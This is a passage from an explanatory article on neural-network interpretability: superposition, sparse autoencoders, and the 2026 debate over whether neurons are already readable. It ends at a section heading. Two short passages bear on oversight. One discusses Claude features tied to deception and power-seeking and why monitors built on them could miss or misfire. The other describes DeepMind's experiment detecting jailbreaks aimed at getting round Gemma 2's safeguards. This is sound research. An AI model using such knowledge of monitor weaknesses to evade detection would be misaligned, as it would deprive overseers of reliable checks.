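In a classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart, for example, a floppy-ear detector would have high importance.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number of features it stores depends on how sparse they are. If the features are dense, the network stores the two most important ones in a dimension each and doesn't store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing opposite ways. At 90% it stores all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

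A simplified calculation shows why the pentagon works. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart. The overlap is then 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between directions further apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then $W^TWx$ is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU removes the false signals, leaving (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The network can make up for the shortfall in feature 1 by lengthening the directions.

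But if features 1 and 3 are both active, the same calculation gives (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0). The output is zero for both active features and positive for feature 2, which was inactive. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active on only about 8% of inputs, so this kind of error is rare enough to be worth accepting. At 50% sparsity, it could occur on about 81% of inputs.

Superposition in this model depends on ReLU. For a version without it, Elhage and colleagues write the loss approximately as

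$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first term falls when the network stores a feature, and the second rises when two stored features overlap. Without ReLU, the second term always outweighs the benefit of storing more features than there are dimensions. With ReLU, negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is active, because ReLU sets the resulting false signal to zero. This explains why opposite pairs appear first as sparsity increases.

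The transitions between these arrangements are sharp. In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, and the network can store the first, store the second, or store both in opposite directions. As the researchers varied sparsity and importance, the best choice jumped from one option to another. In a larger model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

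$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j \|W_j\|^2\cos^2\theta_{ij}}$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$. A feature in an opposite pair has half a dimension, and one in a pentagon has two-fifths. The measured values clustered at fractions like these, which correspond to regular shapes such as triangles and tetrahedrons.

Like the numbers in the residual stream, the numbers in the compressed list have no individual meaning. When the researchers added a ReLU to the middle layer, some neurons represented a single feature and others represented several, and the share representing several grew with sparsity. Another model with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that networks can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. Many of its neurons had one main feature and several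 weaker ones. A person who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would think it had a single meaning. The team later recognized this weakness in its SoLU ratings.

The toy model shows that superposition can arise through ordinary training when the data are sparse, but not how common it is in InceptionV1 or Claude. The researchers chose the toy model's features in advance, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a real network or even an agreed definition of a feature. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. They expected real networks to have superposition and polysemantic neurons too, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes, some of which seemed "too elegant to be true".

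Real features are also correlated. In further experiments, the toy model tended to represent features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in directions that interfere. A polysemantic neuron should therefore often respond to things that rarely appear together, and many do. One language-model neuron that Anthropic later examined responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that toy models represent frequent features better, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changes the degree of superposition. The amount of superposition in a real network may therefore depend on the training method as well as the data.

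### Why the team stopped trying to prevent superposition

Elhage and colleagues thought researchers could build networks without superposition, find the hidden directions in an ordinary network after training, or combine the two. Anthropic tried all three approaches. At first the team expected a network without superposition to be readable but to perform badly, and would have accepted that in a model built only for research.

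*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explain this with a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the next token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three. Its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

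This result makes polysemantic neurons weaker evidence of superposition, because polysemanticity can have another cause. It also explains why a design like SoLU could never have been a complete solution. The team looked for better units in the language model's activations without changing the model itself.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, which stays unchanged. Its encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a list of feature activations, which is usually much longer:

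$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i)$$

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by how active the feature is:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimize the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature and is scaled by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it by making the directions very long and the activations very small.

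Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features: French, with direction (1, 0); computer code, with direction (0, 1); and legal text, with direction (0.6, 0.8). The decoder's biases are zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. On some token, the neurons' activations are 3 and 4. The autoencoder could reconstruct them exactly with either French at 3 and code at 4, which gives a penalty of 0.7, or legal text alone at 5, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Training therefore favours using the single legal text feature.

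Lowering legal text from 5 to 4.95 is slightly better still, because it adds 0.0025 to the error but cuts the penalty by 0.005. The sparsity penalty therefore tends to make features a little weaker than an accurate reconstruction requires.

The autoencoder learns only directions, without labels such as "French" or "legal text". People name the directions afterwards by looking at the passages that activate them. Working out three feature values from two neurons is normally impossible, because many combinations of feature values produce the same neuron activations. It becomes possible only if most features are inactive most of the time.

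Mathematicians and neuroscientists had long studied this problem under the names dictionary learning and sparse coding. Olshausen and Field proposed in 1997 that the visual cortex might use such a code, and Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to transformers in 2021. After reading *Toy Models of Superposition*, other researchers began using autoencoders for the problem independently of Anthropic. Their interim reports led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), which Bricken and colleagues credit. Hoagy Cunningham later coauthored Anthropic's work on the method.

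Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder, although stronger algorithms exist, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information that the language model can't use. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model is.

### Features and neurons in a one-layer transformer

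The first full demonstration, published in October 2023, used a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features. Over 100 million examples, 168 of those features never activated and 292 hardly ever did.

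One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron matches this feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part, and at least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature's direction.

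The team also tested the feature by changing its value. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at its highest observed value made the model produce Arabic script after a list of numbers. These effects suggest that the model uses the feature. The autoencoder was trained without the model's output, so it could have found a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. A second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

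The researchers had picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to study. To judge typical features, coauthor Adam Jermyn rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. This time the samples covered the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. Jermyn rated 412 activation ranges across 162 features and neurons, based on how confident and specific an explanation was and how well it fitted both the text and the feature's effect on predictions. A score above 8 meant, roughly, that something was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for feature ranges and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't suggest what the neuron represented.

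The difference is far larger than the one SoLU produced, although only one person, a member of the team, did the rating. Features also did better in automated tests. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron from examples, then used the explanation to guess which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. It guessed correctly 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

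To check that the autoencoder wasn't just picking up patterns in the text, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled transformer. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

### Can the method work on Claude?

A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model, and many people doubted the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized Claude model at the time. They decomposed the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The stream is also smaller than an MLP layer, so training took less compute.

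They trained three autoencoders. As the dictionaries grew, so did the share of dead features, which never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Features left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead features waste computation but seem to be an engineering problem. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 and a training method that leaves very few features dead.

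The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on mentions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on images of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It responds more weakly to other monuments and tourist attractions. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude started to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

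This is vivid evidence that the direction affects what Claude writes in the way its name suggests. But ten times the normal maximum is far outside the model's usual operating conditions, so the demonstration shows less about what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

Templeton and colleagues tested a feature for errors in code in more varied ways. It responded to the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes. Raising its activation made Claude predict an error message for correct code, and lowering it made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have given if it were correct. With a small change to the prompt, Claude rewrote the code correctly, though they say this was sensitive to the wording.

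For 82% of a random sample of features, the researchers found no neuron in any earlier layer with a correlation above 0.3. Features again scored higher than neurons in automated ratings. The researchers had more difficulty measuring whether a feature activates every time its subject comes up, because it is hard to collect an unbiased set of passages about an abstract idea. This matters for safety because Claude has features related to deception and power-seeking, and a monitor based on one of them would be unreliable if the feature often failed to activate when it should. The monitor could also raise false alarms, since a model needs a representation of lying to understand a story about a liar.

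### How much of the model do the features leave out?

Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by replacing the real activations with its reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues compared how much this worsened the model's predictions with how much removing the MLP layer did. By this measure, their main autoencoder recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and their largest recovered 94.5%.

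Such percentages can make a poor reconstruction look good, because removing part of a model may ruin its performance. In an invented example, a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activations removed and 2.5 with the reconstruction in their place. The autoencoder has recovered 95% of the difference, but a loss of 2.5 might be typical of a far weaker model.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports, citing OpenAI's work, that GPT-4 running on reconstructed activations performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. If the reconstructions lose most of what GPT-4 gained from the last 90% of its training, they could be missing the advanced abilities that people most want to understand.

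Arthur Conmy, a Google DeepMind researcher, replied to calls for this measure that it takes a lot of resources to calculate, because it requires knowing how well smaller models perform. This is a fair practical objection, though it doesn't reduce the loss. Conmy saw the measure as a useful addition to the older percentage, not a replacement.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark tried to reduce the loss by slightly retraining the language model to work with a fixed autoencoder. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics research, this cut the drop in performance by 30% to 55%, but researchers are then explaining an altered model. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) study the unexplained part in its own right in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

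### Is there a correct list of features?

Autoencoders of different sizes learn different sets of features. In the one-layer transformer, the dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, the encoding that one SoLU neuron had also detected. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Larger dictionaries had many more base64 features.

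Anthropic's team called this feature splitting and didn't regard it as a failure. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster with fewer features. If so, the dictionary size doesn't have to be exactly right, and a coarse dictionary could be a useful map of a model too large to study in detail. The third base64 feature supports their view, since it picked out a real distinction that nobody had been looking for.

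*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* examines what a larger dictionary adds. About 65% of the larger dictionary's features repeat or split those of the smaller one, and 35% capture something new. Adding the new features to the smaller autoencoder improved its reconstructions, while adding the similar ones made them worse. But there is still no way to tell when the list of features is complete, and Elhage and colleagues had wanted a complete list so that people could rule out certain kinds of harmful behaviour.

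Splitting can also cause what researchers call feature absorption, where a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not respond to "short" because another feature already represents that word. Anyone relying on the general feature would then be wrong about when the model represents the property.

Newer tests raise a more basic doubt about whether an autoencoder that scores well has found the model's own features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in many settings, autoencoders score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. This result may be compatible with Anthropic's experiment on shuffled weights, though the two seem to conflict. A feature that responds to one word is easy to explain, so it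 can earn a high automated score even if it reveals nothing about what the model learned. It is harder for such a feature to pass tests in which researchers change the feature and observe the model's output.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with known true features, as Anthropic had in its toy models. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, but the result shows that a dictionary can look reasonable and still miss most of the true features.

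### Google DeepMind's negative results

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team published a practical test of the method. They argued that if a method would eventually help with hard safety problems, it should already be able to do something useful that simpler methods couldn't.

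Their task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are text added to get round a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding sentence. The team trained its detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and used different jailbreaks.

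The simple method was a linear probe, which learns one weight for each number in the residual stream from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that combined about 20 features did well on examples like those it had trained on, but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks.

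The researchers had expected the opposite, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should have been less likely to depend on accidental patterns. They thought their autoencoders might have been trained on too little chat data, so they trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

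Autoencoders did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting details, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before running the comparison, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned to tell the examples apart by their formatting.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority, though they thought the method could still help people investigate puzzling behaviour. They based the decision partly on similar results from other researchers. Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods didn't consistently improve results. Kantamneni's team could also find accidental patterns in data without autoencoders.

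Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputed the DeepMind team's inference from its test. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder, which split activations into understandable features and missed nothing, might not produce detectors that work better on new examples. The test also assumed that a detector is more reliable when it uses only a few concepts. Marks preferred tasks in which a person inspects the features and decides which ones a classifier should ignore. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had used this approach to remove a classifier's reliance on gender without examples that separated gender from the property they wanted to detect. Marks conceded that a simpler method, deleting gendered words, later did well on that task too.

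The DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counted against autoencoders. If a simple probe can find a direction for harmful intent and an autoencoder can't, either harmful intent is not one of the model's basic features or the autoencoder has failed to find it. Marks's objection is strong against the claim that the experiment refutes sparse autoencoders in general, but weaker against the team's practical conclusion, because the probe on reconstructed activations wasn't limited to a small set of features and still did worse.

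By the end of the exchange, the two sides largely agreed that autoencoders group activations into useful patterns but don't reveal a model's true components. Marks had always used them this way, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, approximate explanations should be useful already, but accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's components should now be less optimistic. Anthropic continued with related tools, including transcoders, which it used to trace computations through Claude.

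### A return to InceptionV1

Most tests of autoencoders lack an independent account of what the network represents. InceptionV1 comes closest to having one, because Olah's group had already spent years studying its early neurons by hand. In 2024 Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five of its early layers, including mixed3b, which contains the ten curve detectors. Gorton used 5 billion activations and gave extra weight to positions where the network responded strongly, since most positions show dull background.

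Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to curves at orientations that no neuron covered. When Gorton tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves the Clarity team had used, the new ones filled several gaps in the circle of tuning curves. The Clarity team had studied the neurons carefully by hand but could not have found these detectors, because each one is spread over several neurons.

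The autoencoder also separated neurons that had seemed to detect two different things. Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error introduced by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the researcher's choice of penalty affects which features appear.

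Gorton presented these as early examples rather than a systematic survey. The first autoencoders covered only one branch of each of the two deepest layers, on the assumption that features would stay within a branch. Later experiments on all the branches together showed that many features are spread across several. Even the most concentrated feature in mixed3b had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch where curve detectors cluster.

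The new curve detectors are good evidence that learned features can reveal something real that studying neurons misses, since Clarity's work had already shown where the curve detector family had gaps. We would also expect to find them if InceptionV1 stores features in superposition, but they don't establish that it does, because a feature can be spread over several neurons even when there are fewer features than neurons. In October 2026, a coauthor of the original circuits papers disputed the group's main evidence for superposition in InceptionV1.

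## Was the original evidence for superposition misread?

Two examples from InceptionV1, both published in *Zoom In* in 2020, helped convince much of the field that networks use superposition. One was a neuron that responds to cats and cars, and the other was a circuit that seemed to store a car feature in neurons for dogs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his coauthors had misread both examples, and that researchers can usually study a network's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

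Cammarata, now at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. The essay attracted wide attention, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. The essay makes it easy to confuse separate questions. The two examples could be mistakes even if superposition is common elsewhere, and neurons could be useful in practice even if some superposition remains.

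### The two examples as *Zoom In* read them

Neuron 55 in mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had something in common, but concluded from the synthetic images that the neuron was not detecting "some subtle shared feature". Even if they were right, that doesn't explain why a network would learn such a neuron.

In the circuit, a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars and excites a number of neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, although that layer could have had its own car detector. Olah and colleagues thought this was "in some sense, deliberate". The network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them with dogs again, so the mixing couldn't be due to difficulty telling the two apart. They proposed that it saves neurons. A later layer can still determine which one was present,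 as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

In an invented example, one breed of dog activates neurons A and C, another breed activates B and D, and a car activates A and B, all at a strength of 1. A later neuron has weights of 1 from A and B and −1 from C and D. It receives 2 from the car and 0 from either dog, so it can detect cars even though none of its four inputs is a car detector. If the network stores cars this way, some later neuron should have weights like these. *Zoom In* argued that later layers could separate the features again, but didn't present a neuron that did so.

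### V shapes and objects that face the camera

Cammarata thinks the pictures misled the team. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), the Chinese technology site Leiphone's detailed account of the essay, explains why. ImageNet has many photographs of cats and dogs, and feature visualization keeps any change that raises a neuron's activation, so whiskers and fur can appear in the picture even if the neuron mainly responds to something else. A viewer then mistakes the neuron for an animal neuron.

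Cammarata's team changed the constraints on the search to keep it closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it. Neuron 55 turned out to respond to V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

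The flames and the fireboat are the most persuasive part of this evidence, because nobody would expect them from a neuron for cats and cars. The older pictures could also have hidden a common shape, because the diversity term that separated the cats from the cars in *Feature Visualization* compared only textures. Fur and metal would count as very different even if both formed the same V.

Still, the V-shape reading also has to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs. Drawings would be a good test, as they were for the curve detectors. If a drawn V with no fur or metal strongly activates the neuron, and rounding off the point weakens the response, this reading is probably right.

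To study the car circuit, the team used AI agents to trace signals through the network and cut individual connections. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Their pictures showed dogs because the training photographs contain far more dogs than cars, so the search tended to settle on a dog. The car neuron excites them because cars can face the camera too. The signal then goes to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

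Cammarata also looked for a later neuron that recovers the car from its pattern across the dog neurons, and reports that "nothing reads that combination". This is a more serious problem for the original interpretation than the new label for the dog neurons, because a hidden car feature that no later neuron recovers would be of no use to the network. A search could miss a weak or widely spread connection, but the original article hadn't shown one either. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind the team saw, and knows of no other published example.

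The circuit was therefore probably misread, and the neuron may have been too, so neither is good evidence for superposition any longer.

### How a neuron could acquire several meanings

Cammarata still has to explain why so many neurons respond to things that look unrelated. The proposed answer is recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new uses during training that resemble its existing ones, and those lead to further uses in the same way. For example, a language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an example from vision, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Goh and colleagues had described the idea in a little-noticed part of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, but at the time Cammarata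 had not watched neurons develop during training.

Under superposition, almost any two features can share a neuron if they rarely occur together, so knowing one tells you little about the other. Recursive generalization instead connects a neuron's features through a series of resemblances that a researcher can hope to trace.

An imaginative person can find a series of resemblances between almost any two things, so the explanation is convincing only if the intermediate steps appear during training, and in the right order. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held up in every case he has examined. Even so, if a neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", someone who sees only that it is active can't tell which one it is responding to.

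### Retraining InceptionV1

The team had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata blames poor tools and weaknesses in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow". When Cammarata retrained the network with newer methods that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

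Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all of them were broadly readable. The smaller ones had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

This shows that a network can do much the same job with readable neurons, but the improved network differs from the original. To learn about the original, Cammarata retrained its architecture and studied the least readable neurons. They had come to respond to related subjects rather than arbitrary ones.

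The most direct test for superposition was to give a layer far too few neurons. Cammarata cut mixed3b, the layer with the ten curve detectors, from 480 neurons to ten and trained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass this layer. If networks use superposition when they run out of room, each of the ten neurons should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. According to 高, all ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing the separate detectors for each orientation, and two covered various kinds of circle.

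That is good evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons automatically leads to arbitrary mixtures. But later layers could still read information from combinations of the ten. Each of the ten could have a clear meaning, and together they could still carry more information than they do separately. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is still an open question.

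Gorton's results make this question pressing, since the extra curve detectors that sparse autoencoders found in the original mixed3b are combinations of neurons. However, Cammarata found that autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the neurons did, which suggests that the method may have created those features. It can't have created every feature in the layer, since Gorton's new curve detectors responded to drawn curves at particular orientations, much as the known ones did.

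### Neurons in language models

Earlier results on language models were discouraging. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, even by its most generous measure. Newer models often use a different type of neuron, called SwiGLU, which multiplies two quantities together:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

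Here $x$ is the layer's input, and $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights. The first factor acts as a gate, and when it is open, the activation $a$ can be strongly positive or negative, depending on $u\cdot x$. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed direction to the residual stream, so a negative activation has the opposite effect from a positive one. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and examines them separately.

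In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researchers include. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", which the automated tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

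Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look better. If 90% of poles had one job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole, and the two jobs could still differ.

Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The MLP layers of such a model contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An additional shared expert processes every token.

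Tigges and colleagues first tested whether weak activations matter, because Anthropic's SoLU ratings had problems from ignoring them. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about the model from strong activations alone, although an average loss can hide damage to a rare ability.

Next, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

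Agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested how useful these were for prediction:

| Test | What another model had to do with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Say whether a passage would activate the neuron | 95% correct, compared with random text |
| Simulation | Predict the neuron's activation on each token | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron |
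| Synthesis | Write text that strongly activates the neuron | Higher activations than in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The detection test is fairly easy because it uses random text for comparison. A model told only that a neuron has something to do with Colorado could tell a passage about Denver from a random one, but might not be able to predict whether a passage about Utah would activate the neuron too. The simulation test is harder because the model has to predict the strength of each activation, and the predicted values then replace the real ones. Removing a neuron raises the loss, and the simulated activations undo 73% of the most that any replacement could undo. This figure is for strong activations, where the descriptions work best. The synthesis test is a version of activation maximization for text, in which a model writes whole passages instead of a program adjusting pixels.

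Researchers outside Goodfire have also found neurons more useful than expected. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of an Anthropic fellowship, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the apostle. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

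### How many neurons does a model need?

The sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper all come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. This time the researchers fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons they had to keep for each token. In Gemma 3, a family of Google models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rose about twentyfold. The other families of ordinary models, those without experts, showed the same pattern:

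| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's test had also left the shared expert untouched. If that expert's neurons count as kept, the model uses about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

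Expert neurons may look clear partly because of the router. If a router sent only computer code to an expert, a neuron there that responded to any noun would look like a neuron for nouns in code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The researchers haven't yet run this check on the model Goodfire used.

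The objection concerns the amount of work. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a person trying to account for one token in the largest Gemma model would have to consider about 286,000 neurons. None of this contradicts the claim that a typical neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

### Does superposition exist elsewhere in the network?

Readable neurons are compatible with superposition in the residual stream. Each MLP neuron adds its own direction to the stream. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so these directions can't all be perpendicular. If the neurons have distinct meanings, some of those meanings must overlap in the stream.

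Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes this view of models that are close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. A network could correct the errors, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile. There is also some experimental evidence. When a Goodfire method was used to divide a model's weights into components, the MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons. One would expect more components than neurons if each neuron took part in many unrelated computations.

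The toy models remain relevant because they show that training can produce superposition when features are sparse. But it is harder to show that a network computes with features in superposition than that it stores them that way. A later toy model seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that this model mixes its inputs through a noisy residual stream, and they doubt that it computes in superposition. Their result does not weaken the evidence from the separate toy model in which Elhage and colleagues had reported computation in superposition.

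Anthropic's interpretability team still regards neurons as polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) studied a problem that would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features. Features communicate through the crowded residual stream, where the direction that one feature writes can overlap by accident with the direction that another reads. The calculated weight between them may therefore be large even though the connection is useless or slightly harmful. For example, a neuron for Colorado might appear to excite one for Python syntax even though the two are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had already found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

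The same difficulty would arise with neurons. Cammarata's argument about InceptionV1, which has no residual stream, can't resolve it. Superposition in the residual stream therefore has better support than superposition among neurons, and it makes a transformer's weights harder to interpret even if every neuron has a clear function.

### Are neurons good enough for practical work?

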